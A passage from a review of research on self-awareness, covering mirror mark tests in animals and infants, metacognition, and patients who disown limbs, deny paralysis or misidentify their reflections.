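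This is only a single dissociation, because no group had normal insight into perception and poor insight into memory. Judging one's perception may simply be harder, so that the same damage affects it first. Fleming and colleagues consider this unlikely, since both tasks required a choice between two options followed by a rating, and the measure adjusts for performance. However, the healthy group also had lower efficiency for dots than for words. Differences in study time may also have made the memory task easier to judge. Participants studied some lists for half a minute and others for up to a minute and a half, so they could give lower ratings to words from a list they had studied only briefly.

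The study can't show which part of the prefrontal cortex matters, because it had only seven patients and their damage extended beyond the region of interest. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that monkeys needed a different part of the prefrontal cortex to judge their own memories. This is evidence against assigning judgments about perception to the prefrontal cortex and judgments about memory to some other part of the brain.

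The temporal patients recalled fewer words after a delay than the healthy group, but on a separate recognition task their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well. This hints that a person may have a poorer memory without losing insight into it. The evidence is limited because the patients performed normally on the recognition task, and neither test asked about their own lives.

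### Whether confidence is about oneself

Hart's participants may not have needed to think about themselves to predict what they would recognise, because the signal behind such a prediction may concern only the question. A person's brain could register "probably Helsinki" without representing anyone as the one who knows it, just as a weather forecast can give a 70 per cent chance of rain without describing the forecaster.

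Some feelings of knowing depend heavily on the question. In a study of the tip-of-the-tongue state, Koriat and a colleague gave people definitions and asked for the words. They randomly split the participants into two groups and counted how often each definition produced the state in each group. The two sets of counts correlated at 0.62, so the definition alone partly predicts whether a person will have this feeling. Definitions that repeat themselves, and words with many close neighbours, tend to make people feel too sure that they know the answer.

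On the other hand, a question is always familiar to a particular person. The problem 23 × 27 felt familiar to Reder and Ritter's participants because they had practised it. Their feeling therefore depended on their own past, but it could guide them correctly even if they never thought about that past. This is not enough for self-awareness as defined here, because a state can depend on facts about a person without making her aware of herself.

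In *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026) distinguish moment-to-moment monitoring from a stored model of one's abilities and limits, and they reserve the term self-awareness for the stored model. In one theory they review, the brain compares current performance with this model and revises the model when the two disagree. The comparison could fail, so that a person never notices her mistakes. The revision could also fail, so that she notices each mistake as she makes it but still believes her memory is excellent. Either failure could contribute to anosognosia, which a later section covers. Asking people how confident they are after each answer would detect the first failure but could easily miss the second.

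Reserving the term "self-awareness" for the stored model seems too strict. If the woman in the kitchen thinks "I know his name", she is already thinking about herself, even if she has no settled opinion of her memory. She would give better evidence of self-awareness if she used her uncertainty to reach a conclusion about herself. For example, after failing to name several actors, she might decide that she is bad at remembering them and pass the next question to a friend. Hesitating before she answers would not be enough, and neither would a rating based only on how hard the question seemed. A monkey that skips a difficult trial, or a language model that gives accurate probabilities for its answers, may also be responding only to the difficulty of the question.

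## Mirror tests and other tests of infants and animals

Babies and monkeys can't rate their confidence or answer questions about a rubber hand, so researchers have to test them in situations where self-awareness would change their behavior. The best-known example is the mark test, which checks whether an animal or child uses a mirror to find a mark on its own body that it can't see directly.

### The mark test

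Gallup (1970) reported in *Chimpanzees* that chimpanzees passed this test and monkeys did not. *Self-Recognition in Primates* (Gallup, 1977) describes the procedure more fully. Four young, wild-born chimpanzees each spent ten days in a small cage facing a full-length mirror. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would to another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't see directly and to pick food from between their teeth.

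Gallup then removed the mirror, anaesthetised each chimpanzee and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. After the chimpanzees recovered, he counted how often they touched the marks with no mirror present. When he brought the mirror back, they touched the marks more than 25 times as often. Some also looked at and smelled the fingers they had used.

The animals might have touched the marks for reasons other than recognising themselves. Gallup included three checks against this, and later researchers added a fourth, a sham mark applied in the same way as the real one but invisible to the animal.

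| Check | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Dye with no smell or feel | The animal feels or smells the mark |
| A period with the mark but no mirror | The animal touches that part of its face anyway |
| Marked animals that have never seen a mirror | The sight of a marked face is enough to prompt touching |
| A sham mark | The marking procedure causes the touching |

Gallup tried the dye on his own skin beforehand and could not feel it. Two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored their marks and behaved as if they were facing another chimpanzee.

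Amsterdam (1972), in *Mirror self-image reactions before age two*, gave a similar test to 88 infants aged 3 to 24 months, with a spot of rouge on the side of the nose. Bard, Todd and colleagues, in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, note that she and Gallup worked independently. Infants between about 6 and 12 months treated the reflection as a playmate. Many older infants became wary or embarrassed in front of it, and 65 per cent of those aged 20 to 24 months recognised themselves. Infants typically begin touching the mark between 15 and 20 months, according to Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of visual self recognition in infancy*.

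### Which animals pass

Even many chimpanzees fail the mark test. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 per cent of 97 chimpanzees passed. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* (Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün, 2008) describes a survey of 92 chimpanzees in which only 21 clearly used the mirror to explore themselves, and about half of those passed. Age explains some of the failures. About three-quarters of the young adults in that survey explored themselves, but far fewer of the younger and older chimpanzees did.

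The results for most other species rest on very few animals.

| Animal | Animals that passed | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Orangutan | 50 per cent of 6 | Small sample |
| Gorilla | 30 per cent of 15 | Some studies found no passes |
| Asian elephant | 1 of 3 | Small sample |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 of 4 | Dolphins can't touch a mark, so researchers judge whether they turn it towards the mirror |
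| Beluga whale | 1 of 2 | She passed only one of a series of tests |
| Magpie | 2 of 5 | A replication failed |
| Cleaner wrasse | 17 of 18 | The fish may feel the mark |

The beluga result comes from *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026). Of the four whales, only the two that had used the mirror to inspect themselves received the mark test.

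Monkeys fail the mirror test even with far more practice than chimpanzees need. Gallup gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, and it showed no convincing signs of self-recognition. Yet monkeys do understand something about mirrors, since they learn to turn round and reach for real food when they see its reflection.

Prior and colleagues put a coloured spot on each magpie's throat, or a black one that hardly showed against the black feathers. Each bird had two sessions with each kind of spot in front of a mirror, and two with each kind in front of a plain plate. Two of the five birds reached for the spot with beak or foot significantly more often when it was coloured and the mirror was present, and they stopped once they had removed it. In 2020 Soler and colleagues closely followed this procedure with a slightly larger group, and none of the birds passed, so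 the positive evidence in magpies so far comes mainly from Prior's two birds. Soler's magpies directed more behaviour at themselves in front of a sheet of cardboard than in front of the mirror. They were wild-caught adults, while Prior's were hand-raised, so upbringing might explain the difference in results.

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, has produced much stronger results. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, injected a brown, parasite-like mark under the skin of the throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. A wrasse can't touch its throat, but many fish scrape themselves against hard surfaces to remove parasites. Three of four fish scraped their throats, and only when the mark was coloured and the mirror was uncovered. However, the fish that scraped most often was one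 of three that Kohda and colleagues had already counted as failures, and these three had rarely made the unusual movements, such as swimming upside down, that might be a way of testing the reflection.

In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, a commentary published alongside the study, de Waal (2019) suggested that the injection might hurt or itch. Rhesus monkeys with head implants use a mirror to groom around the implants, though monkeys fail the mirror test when they can see a mark but not feel it. He also pointed out that a wrasse might scrape itself after seeing what looked like another fish with a parasite.

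Kohda and colleagues tested both suggestions in 2022. All 14 new fish scraped a brown mark when they had a mirror, but the six that also received blue and green marks ignored those, although the injections should have felt the same. A deeper injection made fish scrape with or without a mirror, so the ordinary one probably didn't itch. None of six fish scraped after seeing a marked neighbour through glass. These results answer de Waal's objections fairly well. But the total of 17 out of 18 is a little generous, because it omits four fish from 2019 with marks on their heads. Kohda's team could not count the scraping of these four as evidence, since three had scraped their faces before receiving a coloured mark.

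Wrasse that had never seen a mirror behaved differently from Gallup's inexperienced chimpanzees. Five of nine scraped their throats within two hours, a result that Kohda and colleagues (2022) expected sceptics to hold against them. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) saw the same in six of nine fish and took it as evidence that wrasse are self-aware before they meet a mirror. This interpretation has some support, because the fish scraped only after they had stopped attacking the reflection and finished testing it. But a fish might also follow a simpler rule, such as scraping when it sees a parasite on a fish that moves exactly as it does. These wrasse studies all come from one laboratory in Osaka, so a repeat by an unconnected team would be valuable.

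Jun Yokose and colleagues (2023) put white ink on the foreheads of black mice in *Visuotactile integration facilitates mirror-induced self-directed behavior*. The mice groomed their heads more in front of a mirror, but only if the mark was large, they were used to mirrors, and they had grown up with other black mice. They apparently needed to feel the ink as well as see it, so they did not pass a purely visual test.

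### What passing could show

Gallup argued that an animal needs at least a rudimentary concept of itself to recognise itself in a mirror, because without one it would have nothing to identify the reflection with.

A less demanding explanation is that the animal matches the movement it sees to the movement it feels. When it lifts an arm, the figure in the mirror lifts an arm at the same moment, and the animal comes to treat the figure as a view of its own body. This matching resembles the comparison in the comparator model of agency, and it requires no lasting idea of who one is. The least demanding explanation is that the animal has learned to use mirrors as tools. It reaches for the place that it knows corresponds to a spot in the mirror, much as a driver uses a wing mirror without thinking about herself.

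An animal can notice that its reflection moves with it and still fail the mark test. *Crows (Corvus corone ssp.) check contingency in a mirror* (2020) describes crows that seemed to test for this matching movement but then failed the mark test. Pigeons can also detect the match without recognising themselves. Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021) therefore propose, in *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, that detecting synchronous movement and understanding that the reflection is oneself are two independent abilities.

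Photographs can test whether self-recognition requires matching movements, because a photograph doesn't move. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, showed ten wrasse photographs of themselves and of strangers. Before seeing a mirror, the fish attacked both about equally. After the fish passed the mark test, the number of attacks in five minutes depended on whose face was in the photograph.

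| Photograph | Mean number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Own face and body | 1.4 |
| Own face on a stranger's body | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face on own body | 19.0 |
| Stranger's face and body | 20.2 |

The fish had evidently learned what their own faces looked like, but perhaps only as the faces of harmless companions. To test this, Kohda and colleagues compared the fish's reactions to photographs of their own faces and of a familiar neighbour's. Eight fish attacked the neighbour's photograph more often than their own (9.1 times against 1.5). However, the neighbour was a real rival, and its photograph appeared where a neighbour would be trespassing, so the fish may still have taken their own faces for those of harmless companions.

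Better evidence comes from photographs with a brown mark on the throat. Six of eight fish scraped their own throats after seeing a marked photograph of themselves, and none did so after seeing a marked photograph of a familiar fish. But three of the six scraped only once, and one fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes. If larger samples confirm the result, wrasse must do more than match movements. They may still have learned their own faces by matching movements, as Kohda and colleagues suggest.

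Even then, linking a particular face to one's own throat requires much less than thinking about oneself. In 2019 Kohda and colleagues concluded that their fish had met the criteria of the test, but that this did not show self-awareness. By 2023 they thought that the fish probably had a mental image of themselves and private self-awareness, meaning awareness of their own mental states. The results with photographs are much better evidence for the mental image than for awareness of mental states.

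Some monkeys pass the mark test after training, which is hard to reconcile with Gallup's explanation. In *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (2017), Liangtang Chang and colleagues taught three rhesus monkeys to touch a spot of laser light that was projected onto a board beside them and visible only in a mirror. After several weeks, the monkeys also touched a spot on their faces, where they had never practised, and passed the standard mark test. Back in their cages, they used mirrors to explore parts of their bodies they normally couldn't see, while untrained monkeys did not.

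Chang's monkeys had practised matching what they saw in the mirror to where they felt their hands were, and this matching explains their success well. Learned mirror use can explain why they touched the spots, but it explains less well why they went on to inspect themselves without a reward. If passing the mark test requires a concept of oneself, the monkeys either gained one from a few weeks of touching dots, which is hard to believe, or already had one and lacked only the skill to use a mirror. In the second case, failing the test would be weak evidence that an animal has no concept of itself.

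De Waal gives no weight to a response that took thousands of rewarded trials, and compares it to a monkey typing a line of Shakespeare it has learned. He was criticizing an earlier experiment from Chang's group, which used an irritating laser on the face. The comparison applies less well to the monkeys tested in 2017, because they had not rehearsed the response the test required.

Failure on the mirror test is hard to interpret, even in children. Tanya Broesch and colleagues (2011), in *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition*, tested children in several countries. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* reports that only 2 of the 82 Kenyan children passed. The children were up to about six years old, and many just stood still and stared at their reflections. Children of that age can talk about themselves, so they don't lack a concept of themselves.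 More plausibly, they were unsure whether they were allowed to remove a mark that an adult had put there. An animal may also fail for a reason unrelated to self-recognition, such as not caring about paint. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* checked that its gorillas were interested in such marks, but many studies have no such check.

De Waal thinks self-awareness comes in degrees, which a pass-or-fail test can't show. Capuchin monkeys fail the mark test, but they don't simply take the reflection for a stranger. Females made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflections than with an unfamiliar monkey. He adds that every animal needs some sense of itself. For example, a monkey has to know whether a branch will bear its weight before it jumps. This argument is persuasive about implicit self-awareness but less so about self-awareness in the strict sense,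 since a monkey could learn which branches hold without making itself the object of its awareness.

An untrained animal that passes the mirror test appears to be able to use its reflection as information about its own body. That is reasonable evidence of self-recognition, although the test can't show how much the animal understands about itself. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that an animal lacks self-recognition.

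### Tests of the other functions without words

Researchers often test agency in infants by checking whether they notice the link between their movements and what they see. Lorraine Bahrick and John Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency*, showed five-month-olds a live video of their own legs beside a video of legs that did not move with theirs. The infants looked longer at the video that didn't match, so they could tell the two apart. But unlike the experiments with moving rubber hands, the test did not include passive movement, so the infants may have relied only on sensations from their legs. De Waal mentions a similar result in macaques, which can distinguish a cursor they control from one that moves by itself.

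In *Body Perception in Newborns* (2013), Maria Laura Filippetti and colleagues adapted the rubber hand illusion for babies in their first days of life. An experimenter stroked the baby's cheek with a brush while the baby watched a video of another infant's face being stroked, either at the same time or after a delay. Newborns looked longer when sight and touch matched, but not when the face was upside down. They can therefore detect the kind of match that produces a sense of ownership in adults, but looking times can't establish whether they feel that the face is theirs.

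Older children and animals can show knowledge of their bodies by moving when their bodies are in the way. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, had elephants stand on a mat, pick up a stick tied to it, and pass the stick to a person. The elephants could pass the stick only after stepping off the mat. They stepped off significantly more often than in control trials, where their weight on the mat made no difference. The test needed no mirror, and it required the elephants to take account of their bodies as heavy objects, which goes beyond anything the newborns did.

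Lara Maister and colleagues (2017) tested interoception in *Neurobehavioral evidence of interoceptive sensitivity in early infancy*. Five-month-olds watched a cartoon shape that bounced either in time with their own heartbeat or slightly faster or slower, and they looked longer when it was out of time. Later experiments with infants have given mixed results, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on movement and touch. In 2022 Joey Charbonneau and colleagues reported the same preference in four rhesus monkeys.

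Louise Goupil and colleagues (2016) tested knowledge boundaries in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*. They hid a toy in one of two places and asked 20-month-olds to point to it after a delay. Some of the infants had learned that they could turn to a parent for help instead. These infants asked for help more often when the choice was difficult, and when they did point, they were right more often than infants who had no option to ask. Shyness or tiredness might also have made a child turn to her parent, but neither would have made her pointing more accurate.

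Robert Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, gave two monkeys a comparable choice. Each monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a test on it. Picking the right picture out of four earned a peanut, and a mistake earned nothing. If the monkey declined the test, it got a guaranteed but less attractive food pellet. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys scored higher on tests they had chosen than on those they had to take, and they declined more often when Hampton had shown no picture at all.

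The monkeys chose before the four pictures appeared, so they couldn't have been reacting to how hard the pictures were to tell apart. Something about their own memory must have guided them, but as with the feeling of knowing in people, it could have been a simple signal, such as the faintness of the memory, rather than a thought about the memory. The same doubt applies less strongly to the infants, because asking for help at least requires treating one's own difficulty as something another person can fix.

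Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested memory in scrub jays, which hide food, in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays* (1998). Jays prefer worms to peanuts, but worms rot. The birds hid both in trays of sand and returned either four hours or about five days later. Birds that had learned that worms rot searched for the worms after four hours and for the peanuts after five days. Clayton and Dickinson had removed the food before these searches, so the birds couldn't have followed its smell. The birds must have kept track of what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson call this memory "episodic-like" because the behaviour can't show that a jay relives hiding the worm. Similarly, an infant may remember where a toy is without having autobiographical memory.

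### The order in which children pass

The table gives a rough order for children in the societies that psychologists have studied most.

| Function | Early evidence | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| Body ownership | Looks longer at a face stroked in time with one's own | First days |
| Agency | Distinguishes a live view of one's legs from other moving legs | 3 to 5 months |
| Interoception | Looks differently at shapes in and out of time with one's heartbeat | 5 months, with mixed evidence |
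| Self-recognition | Touches a mark after seeing it in a mirror | 15 to 24 months |
| Knowledge boundaries | Asks for help when unsure | By 20 months |
| Autobiographical memory | Describes particular past events | From about 2 years; adults' earliest memories usually date from 3 or later |

These ages show when children pass a particular test, which may be long after the function begins. The tests in the first three rows rely on looking times, whereas those in the last three require a deliberate action or speech. The gap of about a year between the two groups might therefore reflect the difference between implicit signals and explicit self-awareness, rather than a difference between functions. For example, a five-month-old may notice that the legs on the screen move with hers without thinking that they are her legs.

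If the order is right, early functions can operate without later ones. Infants detect matching touch well over a year before they pass the mark test, so detecting it can't require the ability to recognise oneself in a mirror. This is only a single dissociation, so it has the weakness described earlier.

The order in which these functions appear can't show that later ones depend on earlier ones. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some never crawl and still learn to walk. In *Origins of Autobiographical Memory* (1999), Elaine Reese and a colleague followed 58 mothers and their toddlers. Children who recognised themselves in a mirror earlier later talked more about past events, even after allowing for their language skills. This fits the proposal that autobiographical memory needs a recognisable self to attach memories to. But the way mothers talked about the past also predicted children's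 memory, and some other aspect of development could speed up both self-recognition and memory.

Researchers would learn more by testing the same children every few weeks. If some children began asking for help when unsure before they could pass the mark test, and others passed the test first, the two groups would show a double dissociation.

### Species that pass one test and fail another

Several animals have uneven results across tests.

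| Animal | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | Declining memory tests; identifying a cursor it controls | Mark test, unless trained |
| Scrub jay | Remembering what it hid, where and when | Mark test |
| Crow | Apparently checking whether a reflection moves with it | Mark test |
| Dog | Telling its own scent from an altered version | Mark test |

All four failures in the table are on the mark test, so it contains no double dissociation. The mark test may just be hard, or unsuited to animals that don't care about marks or that rely on smell. To show convincingly that the abilities are separate, researchers would need to find a species that recognises itself in mirrors but can't tell when it has forgotten something. Cleaner wrasse are a good candidate because they do so well on the mark test, but a fish that failed a test of whether it knows it has forgotten might only have misunderstood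 the task.

Differences between species are also limited as evidence about people, because two functions could depend on separate mechanisms in a monkey and largely shared ones in a human. Similarly, a bird uses different limbs for walking and flying, while a bat uses its wings for both. A rhesus monkey that monitors its memory but ignores its reflection shows that memory monitoring and mirror self-recognition need not go together in every animal. It doesn't show that a person could lose one ability and keep the other. Some patients who mistake their own reflection for a stranger might provide that evidence.

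## Patients who lose the sense of their body, actions or face

Stroke, infection, dementia and mental illness can cause adults to lose one part of self-awareness. Some patients disown an arm, insist that a paralysed arm works or complain that a hand acts against their wishes. A few mistake their reflection for a stranger. Most can still say who they are, so studying them directly tests whether a person can lose one function and keep others.

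### Disowning a limb

Somatoparaphrenia usually follows a stroke in the right half of the brain and affects the left arm, which is typically paralysed. The patient says the arm belongs to somebody else, such as a relative or the examiner. Many patients also have little feeling in the arm and tend to ignore things on their left, a condition called neglect.

Numbness alone doesn't explain the delusion. *Have I Been Touched* describes two patients who could feel touches on the disowned arm once the examiner moved it to their right side. According to *Experiential ownership and body ownership are different phenomena*, they detected every touch but still felt that the hand was another person's. A third patient, FB, believed that her left hand was her niece's. She felt nothing when the examiner said he would touch her hand, but felt the touches when he said he would touch her niece's hand.

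Some patients disown their left arm when they look at it directly but accept it as theirs when they see it in a mirror. *The building blocks of the full body ownership illusion* reports that the delusion returns a few seconds after they look back at the arm directly. Recognising the arm in a mirror can therefore survive the loss of the ordinary sense of owning it, which counts against the 2021 taxonomy, where both abilities fall under body ownership.

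These patients' bodies also seem to treat the paralysed arm differently, which suggests that they aren't just inventing a story to explain why it won't move. *An Overview of the Bodily Awareness Representation and Interoception* describes a weaker response to approaching threats in somatoparaphrenia, but not in patients who only deny that a limb has gone numb. In *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018) describe a patient who briefly regained ownership after water in the ear stimulated the organs of balance, and whose body temperature rose as ownership returned. A single case can't show whether one change caused the other or the water caused both.

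Milder disownership may be fairly common. Cataldo, Tipura and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling covert disownership after stroke*, tested 105 people within 17 days of a first stroke, along with 55 healthy people. The examiner pointed to parts of the patient's body and asked whose they were. Patients also marked a 21-centimetre line to show how much each part belonged to them. About 30 per cent gave an unusually low rating to a hand, arm, leg or cheek on the side opposite the brain damage, and most of these patients had answered the spoken question correctly. But healthy people's ratings varied very little, so a fairly small drop could count as a deficit.

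The experiments with moving rubber hands produced agency without ownership only over an artificial hand. These patients might show whether it can also occur with a real one. In Cataldo and colleagues' data, 24 of the 32 patients with spoken or milder disownership had no weakness on the standard neurological examination, so disownership doesn't seem to require paralysis. But the study didn't measure agency, and the affected part was sometimes a leg or a cheek.

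People with body integrity dysphoria are a better example. *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome* describes them as feeling that a limb does not belong to them and wanting it amputated, but having no involuntary movements. They can generally use the limb at will, so they appear to have agency over a real limb without feeling that they own it. They know that the limb is physically theirs, so the changed feeling has not produced a delusion.

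### Denying paralysis

In anosognosia for paralysis, a patient who can't move her left arm says that it works. If the examiner asks her to clap, she may discover that she can't, or she may claim to have clapped although the arm never moved.

Bottini and colleagues suggest that these two responses have different causes. The patient who discovers her paralysis may have been relying on an old belief that her arm works. The patient who claims to have clapped may have lost the ability to compare intended and actual movement. On the comparator model, her brain still predicts the movement but never registers that it didn't happen. She still has a sense of agency, but for an action she did not perform.

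One patient's response to treatment supports the distinction. Researchers passed a weak current through the scalp over the right premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. Afterwards, the patient recognised the paralysis when trying to move the arm with open eyes, but still denied it when trying with closed eyes or when judging the arm without trying to move it. The current seems to have improved the patient's monitoring of attempted movements without correcting the stored belief.

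An older theory treats anosognosia as a psychological defence against distress. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes some evidence for it. Relatives of patients with anosognosia said that, even before the stroke, the patients had used denial to cope more than other stroke patients had. However, a general wish to avoid bad news does not easily explain why some patients admit that one limb is paralysed but deny that another is, or admit that an arm is numb but deny that it is paralysed. The unawareness is also not always complete, because patients who say they can walk usually don't object to staying in bed.

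Many patients who deny their paralysis (anosognosia) still accept the arm as theirs. The reverse pattern is rarer, but *What is Mine* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) described five patients who disowned a paralysed limb while knowing that it was paralysed. Their brain damage was mainly in the right thalamus, the basal ganglia and nearby nerve fibres, and it largely spared the regions that an earlier study had linked to anosognosia. Body ownership and awareness of paralysis therefore form a double dissociation, meaning that either can be lost without the other.

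Cataldo and colleagues' study adds to the evidence for this split from those five patients. Of its eight patients with both disownership and weakness, six showed no unawareness of the weakness and the other two scored 1 on an unawareness scale from 0 to 3. The anatomy is less settled, since Bottini and colleagues cite earlier work that implicated the right posterior insula in both disorders.

The double dissociation doesn't by itself separate ownership from agency. A patient who knows that her arm is paralysed has an accurate belief about what it can do, but the arm makes no movements over which she could feel agency. Awareness of a deficit is closer to metacognition than to agency.

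### A hand that acts on its own

An anarchic hand reaches, grasps or interferes with the other hand when the patient doesn't want it to. Pacella, Ricciardi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of White Matter Disconnection in the Symptoms*, followed BG, a 71-year-old woman with damage towards the back of the right half of her brain. Her left hand moved against her will, including to block her right hand, and sometimes bothered people nearby. It made dressing, washing and housework difficult. She tried to restrain it, for example by holding it with her right hand.

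Pacella and colleagues examined BG four times over six months. Some symptoms faded within three months, but the conflict between her hands persisted. After two months she scored normally on verbal memory tests and seemed aware of her difficulties. Patients with an anarchic hand generally recognise it as part of their own body, and *Sense of agency in health and disease* adds that they experience their other movements as intended. One man said that his hand seemed to anticipate him, making a movement before he felt the desire to make it.

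The anarchic hand is clear evidence of ownership without control, but weaker evidence that the sense of agency has failed. If BG did not intend her hand to grab something, she was right to feel that she hadn't chosen to do it. Her sense of agency may have been accurate, as it is when a friend lifts someone's arm. Pacella and a colleague have also raised the possibility that the brain does form an intention but the patient isn't aware of it. The syndrome would be a failure of self-awareness as well as of control only in that case.

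Brain scans don't yet show which of these explanations is right. In *Alien Hand Syndrome*, Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010) scanned one patient during both wanted and unwanted movements of the same hand. Both kinds of movement engaged similar networks, including the premotor cortex, but part of the right frontal lobe was active only during unwanted ones. The premotor activity during unwanted movements might reflect an intention the patient was unaware of, or the brain might need the same regions to move a hand whether or not the person intends it.

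People with functional movement disorders have tremors or other symptoms that resemble voluntary movements but feel involuntary. Marotta, Bombieri and colleagues (2017), in *The Moving Rubber Hand Illusion Reveals that Explicit Sense of Agency*, gave 21 of these patients and 21 healthy people the moving-hand task. Both groups showed the same double dissociation between agency and ownership as Kalckert and Ehrsson's participants. Earlier studies had found weaker intentional binding in such patients, so they may have an altered automatic signal but normal judgements of agency. However, the patients in this study were judging deliberate finger taps, not the symptoms that feel involuntary.

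### Delusions of control

Delusions of control occur mainly in schizophrenia. A patient with one may say that his own arm is reaching for a comb but that someone else is making it move. Unlike a patient with an anarchic hand, he is mistaken about the source of the movement, because he makes it in the normal way and often for a purpose of his own. Since he still accepts that the arm is his, these delusions are better evidence than anarchic hand that the sense of agency can fail while ownership remains.

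In 2000 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues tested the comparator explanation with touch. People normally find their own touch less intense than the same touch from someone else, apparently because the brain predicts it. Psychiatric patients with delusions of control or hallucinated voices did not show this difference, as if their brains had failed to predict the touch. The result isn't specific to delusions of control, since the group included patients who heard voices but did not have those delusions.

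Elena Daprati and colleagues, in *Looking for the agent* (1997), found the opposite mistake, in which patients take someone else's movements for their own. Thirty patients with schizophrenia and thirty healthy people moved a gloved hand out of sight while watching a gloved hand on a screen. Sometimes the screen showed the experimenter's hand making the same movement. Patients with delusions of control were especially likely to say that this hand was theirs. Feeling that outsiders control one's movements would not by itself explain this mistake.

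The cue-weighting account of agency can explain both results. If a patient's internal signals about his movements are unreliable, his own actions may feel strange, and he will also rely more on sight, so a hand that moves as his does will look like his. But the account doesn't explain why he believes another person is controlling him. Kandilas and colleagues note that people with depersonalisation feel detached from their own bodies but usually know the feeling is subjective. A delusion therefore seems to require both an odd experience and a failure to reject a far-fetched explanation of it.

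Schizophrenia also affects more than agency. *Self-Processing and Self-Face Reaction Time Latencies* describes experiments in which patients used motors to correct the image in a distorting mirror. They did as well as other people when the mirror showed a door, but they couldn't correct their own reflection. The case for a selective loss of agency would be stronger if researchers had tested ownership, self-recognition and agency in the same patients.

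### Taking one's reflection for a stranger

In 2001 Nora Breen, Diana Caine and Max Coltheart described two men with dementia, FE and TH, who each believed that his reflection was another person. They had lost the ability to recognize themselves in the mirror but still knew who they were, which is a basic part of personal semantic memory.

The two men came to this belief in different ways. FE had great difficulty with faces but understood mirrors. TH could process faces fairly well but no longer understood how mirrors work, and he would reach towards the glass for an object that was behind him. Neither problem is enough to produce the delusion. People with severe face blindness, for example, may fail to recognise their own reflection but can work out whose it must be. Coltheart and others therefore propose a second fault, in the ability to reject an implausible belief. This resembles the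 explanation of delusions of control above.

Mirrored-self misidentification and somatoparaphrenia suggest that body ownership and self-recognition can each fail without the other. Patients FE and TH took their reflections for strangers but did not disown their bodies, while some patients who disown an arm recognise it in a mirror. This is not a full double dissociation, because one disorder concerns the face and the other an arm, and nobody gave both groups the same tests.

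Many patients with this delusion have widespread problems. *WHO IS THAT MAN I SEE STARING STRAIGHT BACK AT ME* (Mouta, Fonseca Vaz and colleagues, 2022) describes a 72-year-old who took his reflection for his son, but who was also disoriented, had delusions of persecution and had lost tissue across much of his brain. In *Using hypnosis to disrupt face processing*, Connors, Barnier and colleagues (2014) tried to study the delusion without such damage by using hypnosis to produce it briefly. Hypnosis can show that an otherwise healthy adult can accept such a belief, but not that a patient's delusion has the same cause.

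### Patient R

The case of the man with the damaged insula mentioned earlier, known as R or Roger, tests whether self-awareness depends on particular brain regions. In 1980 herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, destroyed about 90 per cent of his insula and 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate. It also destroyed his right medial prefrontal cortex, part of the left, and the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides. He has normal intelligence but forms almost no new memories and has lost many from the ten years before his illness.

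Carissa Philippi and colleagues gave him a long series of tests when he was 57 and reported the results in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (2012).

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mark test | The experimenter secretly put black eye shadow on his nose and returned him to a mirror 15 minutes later | He ignored the mark until he saw it, then wiped it off |
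| Photographs | He looked for himself in 32 photographs, half of which included him at ages from 5 to 55 | 100 per cent correct on two days |
| Cropped faces | He saw 48 faces without hair, clothes or background, including 16 of his own | He recognised 8 of the 16 and never took anyone else for himself |
| Tickling | He and the experimenter each tickled six parts of his body | The experimenter's tickling felt stronger everywhere except the knees, which were not ticklish |
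| Agency judgement | In 50 trials he moved a box with a mouse that worked for between none and all of the time, then rated his control | Within the healthy range at every level |
| Personality words | He rated how well 270 positive and negative words described him | He called 38 per cent of the positive words and none of the negative ones "very much like me", a normal pattern |
| Personality questionnaire | He described himself twice, a year apart | Consistency of 0.75, against 0.71 in 53 healthy people |

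The mark test is convincing because R, who had amnesia, could not remember the experimenter touching his nose. He wondered aloud how the mark had got there. The photographs are less conclusive, since he recognised only half of the cropped pictures and may have relied on clothes, hair or setting in the originals. Philippi and colleagues point out that his temporal lobe damage could also make faces harder to recognise.

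R's view of himself is stable but out of date. He called himself introverted, while his mother and sister rated him as outgoing. His family said he had been more reserved before the illness. He appears to have kept his old self-description because he can't remember enough of his later behaviour to revise it.

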